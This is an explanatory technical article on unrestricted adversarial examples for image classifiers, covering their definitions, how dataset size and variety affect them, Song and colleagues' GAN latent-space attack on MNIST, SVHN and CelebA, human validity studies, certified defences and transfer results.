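# Scaling unrestricted adversarial examples from small image datasets to large ones

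## What unrestricted adversarial examples are and what makes a dataset large

An unrestricted adversarial example is an image that people assign to one class and an image classifier assigns to another, with no limit on how far the image may differ from any existing picture. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) formally defined the term. It contrasts these examples with an older kind, in which an attacker takes a picture that the classifier gets right and changes its pixels by amounts too small to notice. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) dates the discovery of the older kind to 2013 and reproduces an early case, in which adding faint noise to a picture changed the classifier's label from "dog" to "ostrich".

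An attacker might put stickers on an existing stop sign. Song and colleagues point out that the attacker could instead make a new sign, in a different font or a smaller size, that people still read as a stop sign. Most defences at the time assumed that attackers would alter existing objects.

### Two definitions and a human oracle

A classifier is a function *f* that takes an image and returns one of *K* labels. The image is represented as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The classifier usually computes a confidence for every label and returns the label with the highest confidence. The target classifier is the model that an attacker tries to fool.

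Deciding whether *f* is wrong about an image requires a true label to compare against. Song and colleagues define an oracle *o*, a function that returns an image's true label and in practice stands for human judgement. The oracle is defined only on *O*, the set of images that look realistic to people. Television static has no true label, so it lies outside *O*.

The older, norm-bounded kind of adversarial example then has this definition, where *T* is a set of labelled test images and ε is a small number:

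$$A_p = \{x \in O : \text{there is an } x' \in T \text{ with } \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \text{ and } f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \ne f(x)\}$$

In words, *x* lies within distance ε of some test image *x′*, people give both the same label, and the classifier gets *x′* right and *x* wrong. The double bars are a norm, a way of measuring distance. The ℓ∞ norm takes the largest change to any single number (8/255 is a common limit), the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and ℓ0 counts how many numbers changed. The definition of an unrestricted adversarial example drops nearly all of this:

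$$A_u = \{x \in O : o(x) \ne f(x)\}$$

Every member of *A_p* belongs to *A_u*, because both definitions require *x* to be in *O* and *o(x)* to differ from *f(x)*, and the second requires nothing else. Some members of *A_u* are not in *A_p*, such as a newly drawn 7 that is not close to any test image and that the classifier reads as a 1. An ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong without any attack is usually in *A_u* only, too. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) therefore lists guess-and-check among the ways of finding such images.

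Without a norm bound, the attacker has no starting image *x′* whose label can be reused. Anyone with access to the classifier can compute *f(x)*, but *o(x)* is a human judgement. With a norm bound, the attacker takes *x′* from a labelled dataset and assumes that a small enough change won't alter its label, which is a safe assumption for small ε. Suppose instead that an attacker asks an image generator for a 3 and searches for one that the classifier labels as an 8. The search may end with a picture of an 8. The classifier is then correct and the attack has failed, but a program that compares the requested label with the predicted one will count it as a success. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) raise this possibility about their own generator in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*. Like Song and colleagues, they paid crowd workers to label the images.

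A success rate, the share of attempts that fool the classifier, means little without validity, the share of attack images that people still assign to the intended class. Realism is a separate measure of how hard it is for people to tell attack images from unaltered ones. For example, a lopsided digit in strange ink can be valid but unrealistic.

Researchers disagree about how realistic an unrestricted adversarial example must be. Dunn and colleagues keep the formula for *A_u* but widen *O* to include any image with a recognisable class, realistic or not. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition, which starts from an original image that the classifier gets right. People must give the altered version the same label, the classifier must get it wrong, and people's average rating of how modified it looks must stay within a tolerance of their rating for originals.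 This definition excludes pictures generated from scratch, which have no original, and so excludes the attack that gave the field its name. Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge this and study only altered images. The broader set *A_u* covers both kinds but also includes some unrealistic pictures.

### What the attacker knows and what the defender can promise

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target classifier, including its weights. The attacker can therefore compute gradients, which show how to change each input number to raise the classifier's confidence in a wrong label. Song and colleagues worked in this setting.

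A black-box attacker sees only the target model's outputs. Score-based attacks use the model's confidence in each label, while decision-based attacks use only the label itself, and both require repeated queries to the model. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that one image-translation attack needs hundreds of thousands of queries and a later one, Latent-HSJA, needs under 20,000. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, report 720 queries per image, but their attack uses confidence scores and accepts any wrong label, whereas the Latent-HSJA figure is for producing a chosen label.

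In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the images without querying the target. The attacker fools a surrogate model, which they can inspect, and hopes the same images also fool the target. Chen and colleagues stress that how often this works depends on how similar the two models are. Akhtar and colleagues' definition of a black-box attack would also cover transfer attacks, since the attacker knows nothing about the target's internals, but an attack that never queries the target requires different resources and has a different weakness.

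Adversarial training defends a classifier by adding adversarial images to its training data, so that it learns to label them correctly. The version that Song and colleagues considered the strongest at the time trains on norm-bounded images.

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change smaller than ε to a given image can alter the classifier's output. One of the methods that Song and colleagues tested provided this proof for 94.2% of the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to them, these methods required too much computation in 2018 to work on larger datasets.

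The proof covers only images within ε of the test image, so an unrestricted attack can succeed without contradicting it. Unrestricted examples can lie far outside that range. Dunn and colleagues chose ten of their generated digits that looked like the training set and searched for the nearest training image to each. The smallest distance they found was 0.838 in the ℓ∞ norm, compared with about 0.1 for a typical norm-bounded attack.

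### Four ways for a dataset to be large

For an attacker who has to produce new images, four properties of a dataset matter more than its number of images, which is what "large" usually refers to. These four properties do not always increase together.

Resolution is the easiest to measure. A grey MNIST digit of 28 × 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Each has 32 × 32 pixels with three numbers per pixel, or 3,072 in all. ImageNet is the standard collection of photographs for testing classifiers, which usually take its images at 224 × 224 pixels in colour. Each image is then 150,528 numbers, 192 times as many as an MNIST digit.

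The number of classes ranges from two, for a task such as telling men's faces from women's, to 1,000 in ImageNet. More classes give an attacker more wrong labels to aim for, many of them similar to the correct one. They also make the results harder to check, because nobody can keep 1,000 labels in mind. For this reason, when Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation images with trained annotators in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, they handed out the classes in related groups.

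Variety within a class is harder to pin down. Handwritten 3s differ in slant and stroke. Photographs of one breed of dog differ in pose, lighting, background, distance and what else is in the frame. A rough measure is intrinsic dimension, the number of independent variables needed to describe how the images in a set differ. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from distances between neighbours. If a set varies in *d* independent ways, the number of images within distance *r* of a given one grows roughly as *r* to the power *d*, so the rate of growth reveals *d*. Take the *k* nearest neighbours of an image *x* and call their distances from it *r_1*, *r_2* and so on up to *r_k*, the farthest. The estimate of *d* at *x* is then

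$$d(x) \approx \frac{k-1}{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_{k-1})}$$

In a test on artificial dog pictures in which only ten hidden variables could change, the method's estimate settled around ten. On real data with *k* = 20, the estimate was 13 for MNIST and 43 for ImageNet.

Those figures describe whole datasets, so they reflect differences between classes as well as within them. They also depend heavily on the method: *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) estimates about 97 for MNIST using a different one. The ranking of the datasets is more reliable. MNIST, SVHN (photographed house-number digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet kept the same order at all four values of *k* that Pope and colleagues tried, though CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, moved from level with SVHN to level with CIFAR-10. The order also held when they shrank every image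 to 32 × 32 and measured pairs of classes instead of whole datasets. Using pairs comes closer to measuring variety within a class, and using one image size rules out resolution as the explanation.

The last property is label ambiguity, which is how often people disagree about the right answer or find several. MNIST has hardly any. Song and colleagues had five crowd workers label each test digit, and the majority matched the official label 99.6% of the time. They did not use CIFAR-10 because its labels are harder for crowd workers. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, later collected the full spread of human answers for each CIFAR-10 test image. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) uses those answers to calculate a score that rises with disagreement. Over 80% of the images score below 0.1, so the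 ambiguity is mostly limited to a minority of images.

Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong, that 33.3% of the images show objects from more than one class, and that 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Earlier relabellings put the share with several classes between 11.0% and 21.6%; Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to having at first marked everything visible. The annotators corrected one label from Saharan horned viper to sidewinder, two snakes that most people cannot tell apart, by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

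This undermines the definition, because *o* is supposed to return one label. For example, ImageNet labels one photograph of a desk "computer mouse" although a keyboard is in plain view. If an attack changes the classifier's answer from "mouse" to "keyboard", it counts as a success under the official label, even though the new answer is also correct. Fazlija and colleagues rule such images out by assuming exactly one correct class. The new labels alone raised the measured accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on ImageNet from 72.5% to 77.6%, so a good part of its apparent errors were correct answers. For classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels, the usual targets of these attacks, the gain was at most 1.2 points. That gain is an average over ordinary photographs, however, so it may understate the problem for attacks, which search for exceptional images.

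The table compares the datasets that recur in this literature on the four axes. Its variety column gives Pope and colleagues' estimates at *k* = 20.

| Dataset | Numbers per image | Classes | Variety (intrinsic dimension) | Label ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28 × 1 = 784 | 10 | 13 | Very low |
| SVHN | 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 | 10 | 19 | Low |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 | 10 | 26 | Low for most images |
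| CelebA, reduced to 64 × 64 | 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 | 2 for gender | 26 | Low for gender |
| High-resolution faces | 196,608 at 256 × 256; 3,145,728 at 1,024 × 1,024 | 2 for a single attribute | No estimate; faces only | Low for gender |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 | 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 | 1,000 | No estimate at this size | High, with less detail to judge by |
| ImageNet at 224 × 224 | 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 | 1,000 | 43 | High; a third of images have several labels |

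A 1,024 × 1,024 face image has about 21 times as many pixel values as an ImageNet input, but every image in such a set shows the same kind of object, so an attack that works there has been shown to handle high resolution and little else. ImageNet at 64 × 64 is the opposite case, with all 1,000 classes but no more pixel values per image than a small CelebA face. For a proposed public contest, Brown and colleagues built a set of bird and bicycle images that kept the variety of real photographs but removed ambiguity, by including only images that all their human labellers found obvious.

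The axes also don't measure how hard the target is to fool. Dunn and colleagues called MNIST the most challenging dataset for their attack because defenses had worked best on it.

### Families of attack, and three meanings of "flow"

Attacks differ mainly in where the image comes from. Song and colleagues searched the latent codes of a GAN, which are lists of random numbers that its generator turns into images. The generator is trained against a second network, which is trained to detect its fakes. Dunn and colleagues retrained the generator itself until its output fooled one particular target. Other attacks use a normalizing flow or a much larger GAN. Some start from a real photograph and move its pixels, change its textures or recolour it, sometimes only in areas where many colours look natural, such as a background wall. Much of the recent work uses diffusion models, which make an image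 by removing noise over many steps. An attack can use a generator and still be restricted. AdvFlow, as Chen and colleagues describe it, searches the latent codes of a normalizing flow and then forces the result back within a fixed distance of the original. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) is a borderline case because its method encourages a pixel limit but does not strictly impose it.

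The word "flow" appears in three different terms. A normalizing flow is a generator that can also be run backwards, from an image to the exact latent code that produces it, and the code has as many dimensions as the image. A flow field is unrelated to normalizing flows and specifies how far to move each pixel of an existing image. Flow matching trains a generator by having the network learn a velocity that carries random noise to a finished image. In rectified flow, a popular variant, the training paths are straight lines, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, from noise $x_0$ to image $x_1$. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) calls these velocities "flow fields", although they change the values of the whole image rather than moving pixels within it.

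Attackers have begun to use flow matching too. *Adv-TGD* (2026) moves a face-impersonation attack from a diffusion model to FLUX, a generator trained this way, and reports more pixel-level noise in the results. *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching via Randomized Exploration* (2025) uses flow matching to train a generator that produces slightly altered copies of existing images, so it is closer to older, norm-bounded attacks.

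## Searching a generator's latent space: the attack on digits and faces

A small change to a generator's latent code usually changes the image in a coherent way, for example by thickening a stroke or tilting a digit, whereas a small random change to the pixels only adds noise. An attacker can therefore take a trained generator as it is and search its codes for one whose image the target classifier gets wrong. Song and colleagues' attack works this way, starting each search from a random code, whereas an earlier method started from an existing image.

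### Starting from an existing image

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a GAN without class labels and then trained an inverter, a network that maps an image back to a latent code. If *G* is the generator and *I* the inverter, an image *x* has the code *I(x)*, and the attack looks for the nearest code whose image gets a different label:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \|z - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(z)) \ne f(x)$$

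The search needs only the classifier's labels. It draws 5,000 random codes within 0.01 of *I(x)*, generates their images and queries the classifier about each one. If no label changes, it draws another 5,000 codes between 0.01 and 0.02 away, and continues outwards until one does. Against LeNet, a small digit classifier with 98.71% accuracy, the adversarial codes lay 1.61 away on average. Reaching that distance in steps of 0.01 takes 161 rounds and about 800,000 queries. Zhao and colleagues also describe a version that starts with a wide range and narrows it, which was about four times faster. Neither version uses gradients, so both work on classifiers that have none, such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

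The method gives the generated image the label of *x*, assuming that a nearby code produces an image of the same class. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say that some of their images seem to change class when the search has to go far. Their experiment on 64 × 64 photographs of churches and towers shows how the class can change. To change the classifier's answer from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings or turned a tree into a tower, and "tower" is a defensible label for an image that now contains one. In a pilot study with 20 digits and 13 responses per question, people said that 88% of the images made against a random forest looked handwritten, and 71% of those made against LeNet. The study measured realism but not validity, because it didn't ask which digit each image showed.

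### A generator that takes a class label

Without a starting image, the attacker needs another way to fix the intended class. Song and colleagues used an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), whose generator *g(z, y)* takes a class label *y* as well as a latent code *z*. Each number in the code comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two other networks train alongside the generator. The discriminator *d* gives an image a score for how real it looks, and the auxiliary classifier *c* estimates its class. Training adjusts the generator to minimise

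$$-\mathbb{E}\big[d(g(z,y)) + \log c(y \mid g(z,y))\big]$$

where *c(y | x)* is the confidence of *c* that image *x* belongs to class *y*, and the average runs over random codes and labels. The generator therefore improves by making images that *d* scores as real and that *c* assigns to the requested class. (The paper prints a minus sign before the logarithm, presumably by mistake, since that would reward images of the wrong class.) Meanwhile *d* learns to score real images above generated ones, and *c* learns from the labels of real images.

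Song and colleagues assumed that an attacker can collect many images, so they trained the generator on all available data, including the test sets. For SVHN, they used 630,420 images to train the generator and 73,257 to train the target classifier.

### The three terms of the search

The attacker picks a source class *y_s*, which people should see in the image, and a target class *y_t*, which the classifier should output. Suppose these are 3 and 8. The attacker draws a random code *z⁰*, which the generator turns into an ordinary 3, and then adjusts the code to minimise the loss $L = L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count, and the terms are:

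$$L_0 = -\log f(y_t \mid g(z, y_s))$$

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\{|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\ 0\}$$

$$L_2 = -\log c(y_s \mid g(z, y_s))$$

Here *f(y | x)* is the target classifier's confidence in label *y*, *m* is the length of the latent code and ε is a small number.

*L₀* falls as the classifier becomes more confident that the image is an 8. Without this term, nothing would push the search towards a misclassified image, and it would return an ordinary 3.

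*L₁* keeps the code near its starting point. It is zero while every number in the code stays within ε of its original value, and grows steadily beyond that. Without it, according to Song and colleagues, searches from different starting points might all converge on the same image for each class. The term probably also helps validity, because the image at *z⁰* most likely shows a 3.

*L₂* rises when the auxiliary classifier no longer recognises the image as a 3. Without *L₂*, the search could lower *L₀* by generating a real 8. The auxiliary classifier stands in for a human judge, which works only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the target classifier. Song and colleagues hypothesise that the two classifiers are relatively uncorrelated, but this is uncertain because both learned from many of the same labelled images. In *AT-GAN*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) add that the auxiliary classifier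 can assign the intended label to an image that doesn't look realistic to people.

Song and colleagues set λ₂ to 100 on SVHN and CelebA but to 0 in every MNIST experiment, so the MNIST searches didn't use *L₂* and relied on the generator and *L₁* to keep the digit in its class. They didn't compare runs with and without *L₂* on the same dataset, so its contribution is unknown.

The search program computes the gradient of *L* with respect to the code by backpropagating through the classifier and then the generator. It moves the code a small step in the direction that lowers *L* and repeats this between 100 and 500 times, depending on the dataset. The weights of all the networks stay fixed. If the classifier labels the final image an 8, the search ends; otherwise, the program draws a new *z⁰* and starts again. For an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, *L₀* uses whichever wrong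 label has the highest confidence.

### Adding noise, and the link to norm-bounded attacks

A generator cannot produce every possible image of a 3. To widen its range, Song and colleagues also tried adding a little noise to its output:

$$g(z, y_s) + \epsilon_{\text{attack}} \tanh(\tau)$$

The array τ has one entry for each pixel value in the image, and the search adjusts it together with *z*. Because tanh returns values between −1 and 1, the noise changes each pixel value by at most ε_attack.

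Three changes turn the noise-augmented attack into an ordinary norm-bounded attack. A lookup table replaces the AC-GAN, taking a number as its code and returning the test image with that number. An infinitely large λ₁ prevents the search from moving to another image, and λ₂ is set to 0. Only the noise can then change, so the attack searches for a change of at most ε_attack per pixel value that makes the classifier mislabel a given test image. This is essentially the objective of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard norm-bounded attack that takes repeated gradient steps on the pixels and keeps the result within the limit.

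### What the success rate counts

Song and colleagues showed every attack image to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each page displayed ten images with buttons for the possible labels and an "N/A" button for images that looked illegitimate or belonged to no class. They took the majority vote as each image's true label.

Their program keeps restarting its search until the classifier makes the intended error, so workers saw only images that had already fooled the classifier. The "success rate" they report is the share of these images that workers assigned to the source class, so it measures validity and doesn't count failed searches.

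Under the majority vote, an image that three workers call a 3 and two call an 8 counts as a full success. All five workers chose the same label for only about half of the attack images, with some variation between datasets.

### Two certified classifiers

The first targets were two MNIST classifiers with certified defences. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, trained a network with one hidden layer and proved that changing each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, cannot raise its test error above 35%. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, proved a limit of 5.8% for a deeper network. Their method computes a region containing every output the network could give when each pixel of a test image changes by up to 0.1. The region is larger than necessary,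 but its shape is simple enough to check whether the correct class scores highest throughout it. If so, no allowed change to that image can cause an error.

Song and colleagues made 1,000 untargeted images of each digit for each classifier, without added noise. Workers saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the images that fooled Raghunathan and colleagues' classifier and in 88.8% of those that fooled Wong and Kolter's.

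Neither result contradicts the proofs, because a newly generated 3 usually lies outside all the regions they cover. Wong and Kolter's method can also check a new image whose true label is unknown, but it then proves only that all nearby images get the same label, which they point out may still be wrong. A generated 3 passes the check if the classifier labels it and everything near it as an 8. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) produced such images on purpose, using large but subtle changes to photographs. In one ImageNet example, a classifier with a different kind of certificate mislabelled the altered photograph and still certified it out to a radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original.

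The percentages also have different denominators, since the 5.8% limit is a share of all test images and the 88.8% is a share of images that had already fooled the classifier. Song and colleagues state that their attack does not break the defence, because it assumes a different kind of attacker. Even so, a reviewer of their paper for the NeurIPS conference called the comparison "somewhat misleading" and asked for a more explicit warning.

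The attack did much worse on 1s than on other digits. Workers saw a 1 in only 48.3% of the intended 1s made against Raghunathan and colleagues' classifier and in 57.3% of those made against Wong and Kolter's. The next lowest digit was 7, at 80.8% and 81.4%. Without the 1s, the averages would rise to 90.8% and 92.3%. Song and colleagues don't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that a 1 is a single stroke, so little can be altered before it becomes another digit or no digit. Since λ₂ was 0, the loss didn't directly penalize such changes.

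### Adversarially trained classifiers

Song and colleagues then ran targeted attacks on adversarially trained classifiers, with 100 images for each pair of source and target classes. The table gives validity for the latent search, with PGD's success rate for comparison.

| Dataset | Accuracy on ordinary images | PGD success rate | Latent search, validity | Latent search with noise, validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
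| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA (gender) | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The PGD column shows that adversarial training worked against the attack it was designed for, at least on MNIST and CelebA. The two attacks can't be compared fairly, because PGD could aim for any wrong label but had to stay within its pixel limit, and its success rate counts failed attempts. Noise had no consistent effect on validity, which rose on SVHN, fell on CelebA and hardly changed on MNIST.

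The CelebA figure is also less impressive than a comparison with the digits suggests, because a worker guessing between "female" and "male" picks the intended class half the time, while one guessing among ten digits does so one time in ten.

Wang and colleagues later re-ran the attack on their own classifiers. They counted how often it fooled the classifier and reported no human labels. On MNIST they tested four network designs, each trained in four ways, and the success rate ranged from 43.6% to 87.8%. On CelebA it ranged from 81.6% to 99.2%. These figures may include images that had changed class, whereas Song and colleagues' figures leave out failed searches. Neither group reports the share of attempts that produce an image that both fools the classifier and keeps its class.

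The re-run does support the claim that adversarial training gives little protection. For three of the four MNIST designs, the latent search succeeded more often against the version trained on PGD-style images than against the ordinary one, while PGD's success rate fell from 100% to between 5.9% and 36.2%. For the fourth design, a small network without convolutional layers, the latent search's success rate fell from 67.7% to 44.5%. Wang and colleagues had little reason to tune Song and colleagues' method for the best results, because they were promoting a rival attack that retrains the generator instead of searching it. They also found that the latent search took at least 2.5 minutes for 1,000 MNIST images, while PGD took 1.8 seconds.

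### Whether people can spot the images

PGD can also fool the certified classifiers if it is allowed larger pixel changes. Song and colleagues raised PGD's limit until it fooled the classifiers about as often as their own attack had produced valid images. The limit was 0.31 for Raghunathan and colleagues' classifier, where PGD succeeded 86.0% of the time, and 0.2 for Wong and Kolter's, where it succeeded 83.5% of the time. They report no human labels for these PGD images. They then paired each attack image with a real MNIST digit and asked workers which of the two was synthetic, a test in which guessing would be right 50% of the time.

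Workers picked out the PGD images 92.9% and 87.6% of the time for the two classifiers, and the latent-search images 76.8% and 78.2% of the time. The latent-search images were harder to detect, but workers still picked out most of them. Workers would score about this well if they recognised a little over half of the images and guessed at the rest.

Another reviewer of Song and colleagues' paper doubted that the comparison was informative. PGD at these limits mostly adds an easily noticed haze to MNIST's plain background, while the digit itself looks much the same. The reviewer also thought the generated digits looked distorted. Song and colleagues didn't run the same test on ordinary images from their generator, so it isn't clear whether workers noticed the effects of the attack or the usual flaws of a GAN.

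The test covered only images without added noise. On MNIST, the noise-augmented attack can change each pixel by up to 0.3, almost the same limit as for the PGD images that Song and colleagues describe as obviously altered, so it has probably lost much of the advantage in realism.

### Transfer to other classifiers

The search needs the target's gradients, so an attacker without access to the target has to rely on transfer. To test transfer, Song and colleagues took the MNIST images that had fooled the adversarially trained classifier and that workers had judged valid, and gave them to five other classifiers.

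Most of the images without noise failed to transfer. Raghunathan and colleagues' classifier got 22.9% of them wrong, the highest rate of the five classifiers, compared with 4.2% of ordinary test images. A network with the same design as the original target, but without adversarial training, got only 4.9% of them wrong. The search apparently found weaknesses specific to one trained network.

Images with noise transferred better to every classifier except Raghunathan and colleagues', where the rate fell slightly. Wong and Kolter's classifier did worst, misclassifying 37.0% of them, and the network with the target's design misclassified 21.7%. The noise may explain much of the increase, because its limit of 0.3 is three times the pixel change that the certified defences were built to withstand.

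Wang and colleagues found similar rates when they tested transfer without noise or human labels. Images made against one MNIST network fooled another between 20.1% and 23.8% of the time, depending on how the second network was trained. The range for CelebA was 9.6% to 38.8%.

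## Why the attack succeeds on small datasets

Workers saw the intended class in 84% to 92% of the digits and faces that had fooled a classifier. To succeed, the search must find a code whose image the classifier gets wrong, and that image must still show the intended class. Most explanations address only one of these requirements, and those that explain why the classifier is fooled apply equally to large datasets.

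### Small changes that add up

Song and colleagues explain the attack's success with an argument that other researchers first made about norm-bounded attacks. Suppose a two-class classifier picks a class by the sign of a score $s(x)$, and the score is roughly linear, $s(x) \approx w^T x + b$, with one weight for each pixel value. An attacker can then change every pixel value by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction moves the score toward the other class. Each change barely affects the score, but an image has thousands of pixel values, and the effects add up.

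The same reasoning carries over to the latent code if the generator and classifier together are roughly linear, $s(g(z, y)) \approx w_g^T z + b_g$. Moving each of the *m* numbers in the code by ε, in the direction of its weight's sign, changes the score by

$$s(g(z^0 + \delta_z, y)) - s(g(z^0, y)) \approx \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{m} |w_{g,i}| = \epsilon \, m \, \bar{w}$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the mean absolute weight. (The paper leaves out the weights and writes ε·*m*.) With 128 latent dimensions, a step of 0.1 and a mean absolute weight of 0.5, the change is 0.1 × 128 × 0.5 = 6.4. If the score is the logarithm of the odds between the two classes, that is enough to take a classifier from 96% confidence in the right class to 96% confidence in the wrong one. Steps of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out. If every weight had size 0.5, they would typically change the score by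 about 0.57, eleven times less, which is why it helps to follow the gradient.

The argument assumes an ideal generator that produces a legitimate image of the requested class from any code, so it explains only why the images fool the classifier. It also fits the MNIST experiments better than the SVHN ones. The search penalised movement beyond 0.1 per latent number on MNIST but beyond 0.01 on SVHN, where the same calculation gives a change of only 0.64. Either the weights on SVHN were much larger or the codes moved further than the penalty was meant to allow.

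More seriously, the argument predicts that fooling gets easier as the number of dimensions grows. With 256 latent dimensions, the score would change by 12.8. Even if the weights shrank in proportion to 1/√*m*, keeping the spread of scores over random codes constant, the change would still grow as √*m*. A larger dataset also doesn't always come with a longer code. The version of BigGAN that Pope and colleagues used, a GAN trained on ImageNet, has 128 latent entries, so the worked example applies to it unchanged. The linear argument therefore gives no reason why ImageNet should be harder to attack than MNIST.

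### Whether the generator or the classifier is wrong

In practice, generators sometimes produce an image of the wrong class, so when the classifier's prediction differs from the label the attacker requested, either model could be wrong. Song and colleagues argue in an appendix that the error is more likely to be the classifier's, because a classifier maps many numbers to a few, while a generator does the reverse.

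They prove a result about a random matrix *W* with *m* inputs and *n* outputs, whose entries are independent and no larger than *K* in size. If no input changes by more than ε, then with probability 1 − δ the average change per output is at most

$$4 \epsilon K \sqrt{\frac{m\,(m \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta))}{n}} + \epsilon K m$$

The bound rises with the number of inputs and falls with the number of outputs. At δ = 0.01, it is about 144ε*K* for an MNIST generator with 128 inputs and 784 outputs, and about 1,613ε*K*, eleven times as much, for a classifier with 784 inputs and ten outputs. A small change to the code should therefore affect the picture less than a small change to the picture affects the classifier's scores.

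Song and colleagues say that the assumptions are strong and that they have not proved the result for nonlinear networks. Another gap is that comparing two upper bounds doesn't show which actual change is larger. The entries of a trained generator are also not independent, since neighbouring pixels tend to change together. A small average change can still alter the class, as probably happened with the intended 1s, about half of which workers did not recognise as 1s. Finally, the analysis concerns movement away from a starting image, so it doesn't cover cases where the starting image was already wrong.

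An experiment by Dunn and colleagues provides a rough test of the appendix's conclusion on MNIST. They generated images with a GAN that they had not yet trained to fool a classifier, kept those that a certified classifier labelled as something other than the requested digit, and asked people what the images showed. People saw the requested digit in 66% of these images, which means the classifier had mislabelled them. This supports the conclusion for digits, though by a smaller margin than the attack's validity figures might suggest.

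The calculation again gives the wrong result for large datasets, since it implies that ImageNet generators are more trustworthy than MNIST ones. A version of BigGAN with 128 inputs produces images of 49,152 numbers. For that generator and a 1,000-class classifier that takes images of the same size, the classifier's bound is over 400 times the generator's, compared with eleven times on MNIST.

### How much a generator has to learn

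The appendix doesn't discuss how hard it is to train a good generator. A generator for a breed of dog has much more variety to learn than one for handwritten 3s. Intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which images vary, is a rough measure of this difference. Pope and colleagues estimate it at 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on how many neighbours the calculation uses.

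These differences matter more than they seem to, because the number of examples needed to learn a set of images can grow exponentially with its intrinsic dimension. For example, halving the distance between a generator's training images in *d* dimensions takes 2 to the power *d* times as many images, which is about 8,000 times as many for *d* = 13 and nearly nine trillion times as many for *d* = 43. GANs learn from far less data than this calculation implies, so the figures show how quickly the problem grows but don't estimate how many images a GAN needs.

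Pope and colleagues also tested whether intrinsic dimension matters more than image size. They used BigGAN to generate images of two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles, and limited the variety by fixing most of the latent entries at zero. They then trained classifiers to tell the breeds apart. As the number of free entries rose from 16 to 32, 64 and 128, with images kept at 32 × 32 pixels, the classifiers needed more training images to reach the same error. With 128 free entries, resizing the images to widths from 16 to 256 pixels made little difference. On real images from MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, resized to 32 × 32, the number of training images needed mostly followed the estimated dimension, with some exceptions when training sets were small.

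These experiments trained classifiers rather than generators, so they support the explanation only indirectly. The estimates are also less reliable at the upper end. On the artificial basenjis, the estimate at 20 neighbours was 28 with 32 free entries and only about 31 with 128, so the figure of 43 for ImageNet could be well below the true value. Other estimators do not all put the datasets in the same order. TwoNN, for example, puts MNIST at 15 and CIFAR-10 at 11. Pope and colleagues set these alternatives aside because they gave poor answers on dog pictures with ten free entries, where the true figure could be at most ten.

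Low variety is still the best explanation for the high validity on digits because, unlike the two mathematical arguments, it predicts that larger datasets will be harder. The difficulty is in learning which image each code should produce. The code itself is long enough, since its 128 latent entries exceed even the ImageNet estimate.

### Labels that people can check

Song and colleagues chose tasks on which crowd workers would rarely make mistakes. They did not use CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, because the labels in both are more ambiguous than labels for digits or the gender of a face.

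Easy labels affect how successful an attack appears, though they don't help it fool a classifier. Because the workers' majority vote was right for 99.6% of ordinary digits, most of the 11% to 15% of attack digits that they rejected must have been defective. If workers matched the official label on only 90% of ordinary images, even a perfect attack would score about 90%, and nobody could tell the attack's failures from the workers' mistakes. The choice of datasets therefore made validity measurable, but it also favoured cases where validity was likely to be high, because classes that people recognise at a glance tend to be ones that a small generator can draw.

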